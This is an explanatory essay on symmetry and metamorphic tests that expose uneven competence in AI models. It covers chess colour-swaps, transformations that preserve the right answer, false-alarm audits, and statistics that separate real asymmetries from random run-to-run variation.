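# Symmetry tests for uneven competence in AI systems

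## What a symmetry test is and what it can prove

A symmetry test changes an AI system's input in a way that should not change the right answer, then compares the two outputs. In chess, for example, we can take any position with White to move, swap the colours of all the pieces, reflect the board top to bottom so that the pawns still advance the right way, and give Black the move. The player to move faces the same problem as before, only with black pieces. If a chess program puts that player's winning chances at 70% in the first position and 40% in the second, at least one estimate is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing who is really winning.

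Chess programmers have long run this check on their own programs. Crafty, for example, includes a routine (in Debian's copy of *evtest.c*) that makes four versions of a position by swapping colours and mirroring left and right. It scores all four and prints the board if the scores disagree. The routine first removes the right to castle, because mirroring left and right moves the king off the square from which it may castle. According to a comment in the file, the test "catches errors that are difficult to spot otherwise". In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran similar checks on Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays far better than any human, and found that it sometimes failed them.

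### Transformations and orbits

A *transformation* is a rule that turns one input into another, such as the colour swap. Applying every transformation in a family to one input produces a set of versions, which mathematicians call the input's *orbit*. Crafty's two operations give an orbit of four positions. A multiple-choice question with four options has an orbit of 24, one version for each order of the options. Orbits can be far too large to go through in full. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) gives the example of a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines between some of them. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to number the nodes of a 20-node graph, and they all describe the same graph. Often one version in an orbit is the *canonical form*, the one that usually appears in training data or in a benchmark.

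What should happen to the answer depends on the transformation. Consider two equations, x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, whose solution is x = 3, y = 2. Writing the second equation first changes nothing, so a program that solves equations should return the same solution. That is *invariance*. Now exchange the coefficients of x and y, which gives x + y = 5 and −x + y = 1. The solution becomes x = 2, y = 3: the two values have traded places, just as the coefficients did. That is *equivariance*, where the output changes in step with the input. In symbols, with f for the system, x for the input and g for the transformation:

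- invariance: f(g·x) = f(x)
- equivariance: f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right stands for the matching change to the output

An invariant function, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) puts it, "collapses the entire orbit to a single value".

Testers can usually turn the second kind of check into the first. For example, if they reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, the letter of the right answer should move with its option but the text should stay the same, so they can compare the text of the answers and ignore the letters. Tahmasebi and Weber apply the same method more generally by undoing the expected change in each output before averaging the outputs over the orbit.

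Paraphrase and translation fit this mathematics less well because neither has an exact inverse. The test still works, since it requires only a set of versions of a question and a correct statement of how their answers should relate.

An *asymmetry* is a systematic difference in behaviour across an orbit that is larger than the variation between repeated runs on the same input. The comparison with repeated runs is needed because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question.

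### Testing without an answer key

An ordinary test compares an output with the right answer. Software engineers call the means of judging whether an output is correct a *test oracle*, and the lack of a practical one is the oracle problem. Finding the shortest route through a large network is a standard example. Confirming that a route is the shortest might require comparing it with every other route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a, and checking that takes one more run of the program.

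The example comes from *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by the computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu, who also proposed the two swaps for equation solvers. They objected that testers study the test cases that expose an error but tend to set aside those that a program passes, although a passed case may still hide an error. They therefore derived new test cases from old ones. One of their examples is a shortest-path program with a single faulty line that updates distances wrongly. The program returns a plausible route, which would be hard to dispute on a large network. Asking for the same route in reverse exposes the fault, because the faulty line is likely to affect the result differently on the way back.

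T. Y. Chen and his co-authors named the method *metamorphic testing* because new test cases evolve from old ones. A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that relates the outputs. In a simple example from Terragni (2026), *From Untestable to Testable*, a number and its negative must have the same square. Not every metamorphic relation is a symmetry. For instance, if a database search returns records that meet any of several conditions, removing one condition should return a subset of the original results.

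The method has found faults that other testing missed. In a review also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) describe how testers used one simple relation to find more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run). The testers deleted statements that a program never executes on a given input, which should not change how the compiled program behaves on that input. When the behavior did change, the compiler had a fault.

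Part of the oracle problem for AI systems is the cost of labelling. Terragni argues that language models' failures can be so sparse, and so sensitive to phrasing, that testers may need millions of inputs to be confident in a model, more than anyone can pay people to label. Labellers may also disagree when a question has several good answers. A metamorphic relation, once written, can be applied to any number of inputs without labels. Terragni's group used 36 relations to run about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models of an earlier generation (GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2). On average 18% of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80% did. These rates overstate the errors because they include *false alarms*, where the transformation changed the right answer or both answers were acceptable.

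Money does not help when a model outperforms its examiners. People can see that a chess engine wins its games, but if it plays better than all of them, they cannot say whether a particular move was right. Fluri and colleagues argue for consistency checks on these grounds, and they extend the argument to forecasts, whose right answers lie in the future, and to legal decisions, on which competent people disagree. In all three areas, the rule that connects two answers can be far easier to judge than either answer. An amateur who could never evaluate a grandmaster's position can see that swapping the colours produces an equivalent one.

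### What a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues state the general rule as follows. Let P be a relation among inputs and Q a relation among answers, such that whenever inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy P, their true answers y₁, y₂, … satisfy Q. If a model's inputs satisfy P but its outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers would satisfy Q. This holds even when the true answers are unknown.

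In a symmetry test, P is "the second input is a transformed version of the first" and Q is "the answers match", after allowing for any change the transformation should cause. The rule also covers other relations. For example, the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower, so if a model forecasts a slower record for 2032 than for 2028, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever the actual records turn out to be.

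A little arithmetic extracts more than the bare existence of an error. Say an engine scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and gives 0.6 to a position and −0.2 to its twin. The true value v is the same for both. Its distances from the two scores must add up to at least the gap between them:

|0.6 − v| + |−0.2 − v| ≥ 0.8

At least one score is therefore off by 0.4 or more. For questions with a single right answer, each pair of conflicting answers contains at least one error. If a model gives conflicting answers on 30 of 100 pairs, we know without an answer key that at least 30 of its 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy over both versions cannot exceed 85%.

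The proof does not show which answer is wrong. It gives no reason to trust the answer to the canonical form over the other, since the model may have got the familiar version wrong and the unfamiliar one right, or both wrong in different ways. Finding out requires outside evidence, such as an expert's judgment, a longer search by the chess engine, or an answer key if one exists.

A symmetry test is also valid only if its rule is true. The colour-swap rule follows from the laws of chess, while a paraphrase rule depends on someone's judgement that two sentences mean the same. Fluri and colleagues mostly keep to rules that always hold, accepting that they will miss some errors so that they can trust the ones they find.

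### Why a pass is weak evidence

A model can pass a symmetry test and still be wrong. An engine that scores every position as a draw passes the colour-swap test, and a program that gives the distance between any two cities as one kilometre passes the reversal test. Chen, Kuo and colleagues define metamorphic relations as necessary properties of a correct program, but these properties are not sufficient to show that a program is correct. Consistency is a reason to trust a model only to the extent that its likely errors would have made its answers inconsistent. A symmetry test cannot detect an error that affects every version of an input equally.

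A pass also doesn't prove anything about inputs outside the test. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that software testing can show the presence of faults but never their absence. A single violation is still enough to refute the claim that a model respects a symmetry. For some ordinary programs, engineers can analyse the code and prove that a relation holds for every input. This is much harder for neural networks. Fluri and colleagues note that verifying one important kind of invariance, stability under small hostile changes to the input, is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

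Running the same input again does not show how the model behaves on the other versions either. Tahmasebi and Weber prove this by constructing two models that behave identically on the original prompt, however many times it is run, but favour different options when their answers are averaged over the whole orbit. Any procedure that queries only the original prompt receives the same evidence from both models. If the two are equally likely, its guess about the orbit-wide answer is wrong at least half the time. A tester who uses all ten available runs on one version learns how consistent the model is on that version but nothing about the others.

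Using several different relations together reveals more faults than using one. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a perfect answer key would have caught. But those were conventional programs, and it would be rash to expect the same figure for a language model, whose errors need not come from a few faulty lines of code.

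### Why builders may not know where a model is weak

Crafty's programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand, so when the colour-swap test failed, they could look for the rule that treated White and Black differently and correct it. The developers of a language model have no hand-written rules to search when it fails a symmetry test.

Such a model handles text as *tokens*, which come from a fixed list and are often a word or part of a word. Developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, its *training data*. This sets the billions of numbers, or parameters, that determine its output. Developers then train it further, partly on example answers written by people and on people's ratings of the model's own attempts. This *post-training* makes the system better at following instructions. No one specifies at any stage what the model should do with each kind of input.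 Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, including T. Y. Chen, survey 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026). They observe that developers often state the requirements only in terms such as "helpful" or "unbiased", which are hard to turn into exact checks.

Competence learned this way is uneven because the data are uneven. Some languages, formats and phrasings appear constantly and others hardly at all. Training also gives a model no particular reason to treat two notations alike. Karim and Chlon (2026) write in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, "Nothing in the training objective distinguishes a notation from a fact". They studied networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. Engineers can write a command to a robot arm as a target position for each joint or as an offset from the joint's current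 position, and anyone who knows the current position can convert one into the other. A network trained on target positions picked the correct action 53.1% of the time, but only 15.4% of the time when Karim and Chlon gave it the same commands as offsets. Some loss was to be expected because the network had never seen offsets in training, but the commands carried the same information. Engineers commonly choose between the two notations for reasons unrelated to learning, so a builder might never think to test the other one.

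*Benchmark accuracy*, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, is the usual summary of a model's ability, but it does little to reveal such weaknesses. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's questions come in a familiar form and 10% in an unfamiliar one. A model that gets 95% of the familiar questions and 50% of the unfamiliar ones right scores 90.5% overall, the same as a model that gets 90.5% of each. The first model has *uneven competence*, meaning its ability varies across inputs that ought to be equally answerable. If the benchmark contained only questions in the familiar form, this model would score 95%, and its weakness would not affect the score.

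## Choosing transformations that leave the right answer unchanged

A symmetry test can expose uneven competence only if the transformation preserves the right answer, and small edits often change it. Suppose we tell a model "My car has four wheels" and ask whether it follows that the speaker owns a car. The right answer is "yes". If we replace "car" with "vehicle" in the first sentence only, the right answer becomes "unknown", because the speaker may own a quad bike. A model that switches from "yes" to "unknown" has reasoned correctly, yet the test records a violation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *LGMT* to show how a synonym that looks harmless produces a false alarm.

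For each transformation, a tester needs a reason to believe that the original and transformed inputs have the same right answer, or right answers that differ in a known way.

### Four kinds of warrant

The strongest evidence that a transformation leaves the right answer unchanged is a proof from the rules of the subject. In most programming languages, for example, a variable's name is an arbitrary label, so renaming the variable throughout a function does not change the function's behaviour, provided nothing else already uses the new name. If a function keeps a sum in `total` and a tally in `count`, renaming `total` to `count` merges the two variables and breaks the function. Choosing a name that appears nowhere else avoids this collision and guarantees that the behaviour stays the same.

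Even when a transformation rule is proven to preserve the right answer, the code that applies it may contain errors. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 code transformations from 28 publications where researchers had used them on the assumption that they leave a program's behaviour unchanged. They implemented 39, read up to 20 transformed functions for each, and found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

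A rule can also have exceptions that its author never thought of. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of LibYAML, a library that reads YAML data files. The test relied on the rule that extra spaces at the end of a file change nothing. But in certain blocks of text without a final line break, YAML counts those spaces as data, so the library correctly returned a different result. Restricting the rule to files that end in a line break removed only some of the false alarms.

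Where no proof is available, a trusted program can sometimes check each original input against its transformed version. For changes to code, *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) requires that, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same error, have the same visible effects, and either both stop or both run forever. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the practical check is to run the project's own tests on both versions and require the same result on each test. This is good evidence only if the tests are thorough. *Auto-SPT* (2025) searches for the combination of transformations that most misleads a detector of copied code, and keeps only versions that an equivalence checker accepts.

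Ordinary language has no such checker. The nearest substitute is a model trained to estimate whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, apply one in both directions to an original x and its variant x′, and keep the lower probability:

score(x, x′) = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

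The check needs to test entailment in both directions because "The film was long and dull" entails "The film was dull", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one. Testing only whether the original entails the variant would not detect information missing from the variant.

In one experiment on film reviews, Chen and Besenk deleted the word that most influenced a small classifier's verdict, and 17.57% of the variants changed the verdict. The figure fell to 1.71% after they removed variants that failed the entailment check or a separate check for natural wording. But some of the variants they removed were sound. In a sample judged by people, the entailment check accepted 189 variants, and people agreed that 179 of them (94.7%) kept the right label. It rejected 108, but people thought 66 of those had kept the label too.

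The filter was also lenient in some cases. Chen and Besenk set the passing score at 0.08, the point at which a stricter threshold stopped removing large numbers of failures. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit scored 0.65, well above the threshold, though a classifier could reasonably change its verdict from positive to negative.

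Even a filter that is right 95% of the time can leave a tester with mostly false alarms. If it accepts 1,000 variants, 50 of them have a different right answer from the original. A good model changes its answer on all 50. If it also errs on 2% of the other 950, the test reports 69 violations, of which 50 are false alarms. The fewer real errors the model makes, the larger the share of false alarms. It is therefore better to audit a sample of the reported violations than a sample of all the variants.

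Human judgement is the remaining way to justify a transformation, and it is less reliable than it sounds. Chen and Besenk's annotators judged whether a variant kept its label and read naturally, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An entailment filter can process a million pairs of texts, but for a single pair, a few careful readers are still better evidence, because the filter's own accuracy is measured against readers.

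### A worked example: the castling king

A tester can easily get the symmetries of chess wrong, even though its rules are exact. Pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board by 180° takes a white pawn from e2 to d7, one step from becoming a queen. Rotating by 90° or 270° also fails, because pawns would have to move sideways. As Fluri and colleagues explain, the board's orientation matters only because of pawns and castling, so rotation leaves the right answer unchanged when a position has no pawns and no castling rights.

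Mirroring the board from left to right does less damage. Pawns still advance the same way and capture diagonally to both sides, so their moves remain legal. The exception is castling, in which the king and a rook move together, provided that neither has moved before. When White castles on the king's side, the king goes from e1 to g1 and the rook from h1 to f1. The mirror swaps the a-file with the h-file, b with g, c with f and d with e. This puts the king on d1 and the rook on a1, and the mirrored move would take them to b1 and c1. The rules of chess don't allow that move, so White can no longer castle in the mirrored position.

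*Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on mirrored chess positions and tried to account for castling by swapping the castling flags. In the usual text notation for a position, K means White may still castle kingside and Q means White may still castle queenside, with lowercase letters for Black. Swapping K and Q changes the label but leaves the king on d1, where standard rules don't allow it to castle on either side. Chess960, a variant in which the king may start on d1 and still castle, doesn't solve the problem because castling queenside would put the king on c1, while the mirror image needs it on b1.

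Elsewhere in the same paper, Song and colleagues say that a good model should refuse to evaluate illegal positions, and they list castling rights that don't match the squares of the king and rook as one sign of illegality. A model that refused for this reason would pass that test but be counted as inconsistent in the mirror test. Their mirroring procedure also leaves the *en passant* square unchanged. This is the square a pawn has just skipped by advancing two squares, and an enemy pawn may capture it by moving there. If the pawn skipped e3, the mirrored notation should give d3.

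Checking with a trusted solver did not reveal the mistake. Song and colleagues give an example in which both players may still castle on either side, and the chess engine Stockfish gives the original and its mirror image the same score, 15 hundredths of a pawn in White's favour. They take this as confirmation that the positions are equivalent. But both players lose the right to castle in the mirror image, so the balance between them hardly changes. Positions that are not equivalent can therefore get equal scores.

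| Transformation | Exact with pawns on the board? | Exact while a player may still castle? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90°, 180° or 270° | No | No |
| Left–right mirror | Yes | No |
| Colour swap with top–bottom mirror | Yes | Yes |

Testers can fix this by removing castling rights from every version of the position, including the original, before comparing them, as Crafty's old test routine did. They can also discard positions in which a player may still castle.

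### How many reported violations are real

In tests on ordinary language, there is less reason to trust that a transformation leaves the right answer unchanged, and the 560,000 tests run by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an idea of the consequences. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, they searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

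Their tool, described further in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding spaces, and a language model for paraphrases. If the answers are fixed labels, the tool checks whether they are identical. If they are free text, a small language model rates their similarity, and a score above 0.8 counts as the same answer. According to the passage in one test, glaciers form in an area called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after the tool added random spaces.

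The three researchers read a sample of the violations to see how much of the 18% average failure rate was real. The sample size is 937 in their introduction and 967 in their results. The introduction also gives "an average true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", which could mean that 60% were real or that 60% were false. The results give the true-positive rate as 62%, a figure Terragni repeats in his later article. If the sample was 937, about 580 violations were real errors by the model and about 360 were false alarms.

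If the same share held for all the tests, the model would have made a real error in about 11% of them, not 18%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample included three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many there were. The false-alarm rate also ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so a tester who picks other relations should expect a different total.

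Faulty transformations caused the most false alarms. One relation introduces a spelling mistake, which should be harmless, but it once turned "capital" into "apitpul", making the question hard to understand. Comparing answers also caused false alarms. A model asked how Charles I was related to Charles II may say "son" one time and "successor" the next, and neither is wrong. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the similarity score failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. Judging whether one sentence follows from another avoided this problem because the answer is always one of three fixed labels.

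Whether a transformation is valid also depends on the task. "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" have the same answer. Changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" is a similar change of wording, but if the task is to rate how positive the review is, the second version may deserve a higher score.

Repeating a test does not expose a bad transformation. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failing pairs nine more times. Among the audited violations, 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. This is to be expected, because if the edit has changed the question, a competent model will answer the two versions differently every time.

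### Relations derived from logic

Zhou, Li and colleagues tried to avoid these false alarms by making the changes in *first-order logic*, a formal language with exact symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Its laws show which formulas always have the same truth value. For example, "if something is a bird, it can fly" is equivalent to "if something cannot fly, it is not a bird". The researchers took reasoning problems that already had English and logical versions, applied a law to the formula, and had a language model translate the result back into English. The model under test had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown given the premises.

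They used 20 kinds of relation. Ten rewrite a formula, two replace names or properties with new symbols, five rearrange or add to the premises without changing what follows from them, and three rewrite the conclusion. They also used a solver to remove problems with contradictory premises from one of their three sources, because anything follows from a contradiction, so both "true" and "false" would have been correct answers.

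Six models answered 3,091 pairs of problems, and the share of pairs with inconsistent answers ranged from 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner). Newer models have replaced these, so the rates do not describe the best current models. GPT-5.2 solved 73.3% of the original problems but solved both versions of only 56.8%. In another 14% to 22% of pairs, depending on the model, both answers were wrong but consistent, so the test could not detect the error.

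The audit by Zhou and colleagues found 5 false alarms in a sample of 360 violations, or 1.4%. Four came from a bad translation into English and one from misreading the model's output. This rate is far below the 38% in the study by Cho and colleagues, but the audit was also less strict. Cho and colleagues read every violation in their sample, while Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen the 360 first, and people checked only the 54 that it flagged. If the screening missed a bad translation in 5% of the other 306, there would be about 15 more false alarms, and the rate would be about 6%.

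The screening also compared the new English text only with the new formula, so an error in the original pairing of English and logic could still produce a false alarm. But the method probably reduces false alarms a great deal, because the laws of logic guarantee the main step and the three fixed answers remove most disputes about whether two answers match.

### Equal answers, unequal difficulty

None of these warrants guarantees that two versions are equally difficult. One of Zhou and colleagues' relations adds a false alternative to the conclusion, so "TikTok has chat features or video features" becomes "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". The logic is unchanged, but a human reader might well stop and suspect a trick. Rewriting the conclusion caused inconsistent answers in 33.8% of cases, compared with 16.3% for changes to the premises. Some transformations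 make the task harder on purpose. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* includes some that add code which never runs but contains the word an AI agent is likely to search for. This gives the agent another false lead to rule out without changing how the program behaves.

People find some symmetrical versions harder too. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, asked 25 players, from strong amateurs to masters, to reconstruct chess positions from memory. Some of the positions were mirror images, which have the same value in the game unless a player can still castle. The players remembered the mirror images less well. A computer simulation that stored familiar groups of pieces together with their squares also did worse on mirror images, recalling 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 53.3% in positions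 mirrored left to right. Gobet and Simon concluded that experts remember specific patterns in specific places.

This supports an argument that a drop in performance after such a transformation is not a defect. Expertise consists partly of recognising familiar patterns, so an expert given an unfamiliar version must first translate it into a familiar form, which takes time and can cause mistakes. A chess master slowed down by a rotated board still understands chess, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a higher standard. A programmer working with meaningless variable names has lost useful information about what the code is for, although the code still does the same thing. Practice can also remove the handicap. Gobet and Simon cite research in which people learned to read upside-down and reversed text at close to their normal speed after many hours.

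A user still needs to know about the drop, whatever its cause. If a company's code has meaningless variable names, the model's accuracy on well-named code is a poor guide to how much the model will help. The comparison with people does not excuse wrong answers either. A master who sees a rotated board can ask for more time or turn the board round, but a model may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the user has no warning. Gobet and Simon also measured memory, not the quality of the players' moves, so their results do not show that a master would misjudge a mirrored position if he had time to study it.

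I find the reply convincing as far as reliability goes, and the original argument convincing about understanding.

A wrong answer to a hard question is still an error, but it does not show that the model lacks the concept behind the question. Before claiming that, a tester should check whether the model still does worse on the unfamiliar form than on the familiar one when it has more time to reason, or some examples of the unfamiliar form, and whether the gap is larger than it is for people.

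Testers can also measure how unnatural a variant is. Chen and Besenk used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how predictable the original and the variant were, and discarded variants that were much less predictable than the original. When they deleted influential words, people judged that 73.7% of the variants kept their label but only 43.5% read naturally. Discarding awkward variants makes sense if users write polished prose, but it removes the most important cases if users send hurried notes full of typing errors.

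### A checklist for accepting a transformation

1. Write down the rule and its exceptions: which inputs it covers, and how the right answer should change, if at all. "Mirror the board if neither player can castle" is a usable rule.
2. State the task. A synonym that is safe in a factual question may change a sentiment score.
3. Identify the warrant, and use a proof or a trusted checker if one exists. Test the code that applies the transformation as well as the rule.
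4. Look for parts of the input that must change along with the rest, such as an *en passant* square, or an option reading "all of the above" when the options change places.
5. Look for facts outside the text that could change the answer. A translated question about the emergency number may call for a different number.
6. Prefer tasks with fixed answers. For free text, decide in advance which differences in wording are acceptable.
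7. Have people read a random sample of the reported violations, including some that no automatic filter flagged. Publish the false-alarm rate next to the failure rate.
8. Record how many variants each filter discarded, and check some of them for sound tests.
9. Say whether the new version is harder or less natural than the original, and whether real users are likely to send anything like it.

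## Measuring an asymmetry and separating it from chance

Running a model on every version of every item produces a grid of answers, with a row for each item and a column for each version. Different summaries of this grid can give very different impressions. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. The model's answers differed between two orders of the same question 42% of the time, but 77% of the questions changed answer at least once across the eight orders. Either figure could be called "the flip rate", so readers need to know which one is being reported.

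### Five summaries of one grid

Suppose a test has N items, each in K versions. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of item i correctly and 0 otherwise.

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ | How often is the model right if the version is picked at random? |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ | On what share of items is the model right in every version? |
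| Flip rate | (items whose K answers are not all the same) / N | How often does the answer vary across versions? |
| Capability-loss rate | b / (b + s) | Of the items solved in canonical form, what share does the model miss after the transformation? |
| Spread across positions | maxₚ Aₚ − minₚ Aₚ | Does accuracy depend on where the right answer stands? |

In the capability-loss rate, b is the number of items answered correctly in canonical form but incorrectly in the variant, and s is the number answered correctly in both. Aₚ is the accuracy when the right answer is in position p. Testers calculate the flip rate after undoing any expected change in the answers.

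Papers use the term "flip rate" differently. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of pairs of versions that disagree, which is the 42% in the example above. Adding versions does not in itself raise this pairwise rate, but it can raise, and never lowers, the share of items that flip between at least one pair of versions.

Flip rate and spread measure different faults. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured spread as the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. When they told the small model Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its spread fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but its flip rate fell only from 55% to 53%. The model still changed its answers about as often, but the changes hardly favoured particular positions any more.

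Spread is meaningful only if every question appears with its right answer in every position. Hanna and Feng found 41 questions whose right answer was an option like "all of the above", and in 37 of them that option came last, as option D. When they removed such questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions whose right answer was D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. In the original order, the difficulty of these questions had looked like a bias against option D.

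### A worked table

Suppose we test a model on 400 items, each in its original form and in one variant.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 290 | 110 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5%, and the average is 73.75%. Worst-case accuracy is 65%, because the model gets 260 items right both times. Correctness flips on 40 + 30 = 70 items, or 17.5%. The capability-loss rate is 40/300, or 13.3%. The flip rate in answers could be higher than 17.5%, because the model may have given two different wrong answers to some of the 70 items it missed twice.

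To see whether the variant is harder for the model, we need only the 70 items on which the two versions disagree. If the transformation did no net harm, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and we would expect about 35 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one. With b for the losses and c for the gains:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / 70 ≈ 1.43

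Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23), so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence of harm.

It is also weak evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from −1.6 to 6.6 points, so the true effect could be a slight improvement or a loss of more than six points. To claim that an effect is negligible, a tester should run an equivalence test, which means choosing a margin in advance and showing that the effect lies inside it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports such tests on questions from the American law school admission exam. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reordering the options changed accuracy by less than two points in each section.

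McNemar's test cannot detect flips that cancel out. In the same study, small models changed 25–30% of their answers after the reordering, with about as many gains as losses. The paper attributes this to random responding, which may be right, but a model that reacts to each order in a fixed way, doing better on some items and worse on others, would produce the same balance. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run the same order twice.

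### The rerun control

A *rerun control* sends the unchanged input again under the same settings. Suppose the model's verdict flips on 64 of our 400 items (16%) between two runs of the original. Renaming the variables flipped 17.5%, only 1.5 points (six items) more, and the margin of error on this difference is about five points either way. So the 17.5% figure is accurate, but nearly all of those flips could be due to chance.

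If the runs are independent, the leftover 1.5 points have an exact meaning. Let p be the model's chance of getting an item right in its original form, and q its chance on the variant.

- Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).
- Two runs of the variant disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).
- One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². The excess of flips over chance is the average squared change in the model's probability of success. A careful tester therefore reruns the variant as well as the original. If both flip 16% of the time when rerun in our example, the excess of 0.015 could mean that six items went from certain success to certain failure, or that the chance of success shifted by about 12 points on every item. Running each item a few more times would distinguish between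 these two cases.

Some asymmetries are much larger than the variation measured by the control. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests Jev, a model built to choose among listed options, by asking it to compare pairs of statements. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the two statements changed it 8.8% of the time.

If a model picks between two responses at random, with the same odds each time, two independent verdicts will disagree at most half the time on average. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this limit to language models that judge other models' responses. Swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than randomness alone would produce on average. A judge that always chose the first response would pick a different winner after every swap.

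A rerun control shows whether the transformation matters at all, but not whether its content matters more than any other rewording would. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like gender bias. Yang and colleagues matched the number of words changed in most of their later comparisons, since a larger edit may lead to more changed answers whatever it is about. Changing a diagnosis after a harmless paraphrase is still a fault, but it needs a different remedy from gender bias.

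### Why the same input gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the system picks among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on that question if at least nine answers agreed. Llama-3-8B-instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and on 50% at 1.0. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was consistent on 98% and 94% at the same two temperatures.

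Average accuracy hides almost all of this variation, so a stable average does not replace a rerun control. The smaller model's score varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs at a given temperature, because lucky answers on some questions offset unlucky ones on others. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 four times on 200 questions about a chemistry simulator. The overall score varied by about four points, although the model answered 118 of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

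Flips may also be concentrated in a few items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how often two small models change their verdicts when they compare the same pair of responses repeatedly. The average was about 14% for each model, but the medians were 4% and 6%, because verdicts on a minority of questions were nearly random. If a transformation appears to affect only some items, a tester should check whether verdicts on those items were already unstable without it.

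Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the randomness. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times under settings that should have made them deterministic, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the output when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied.

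For a deterministic model, a harmless paraphrase is a better control than a rerun. Rerunning the prompt would never change the answer, so every flip after a transformation would count as an asymmetry, even when the model was undecided and almost any edit would have changed its answer. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) sorted a model's answers by confidence and found that reordering the options changed 54% of the least confident third but only 8% of the most confident third.

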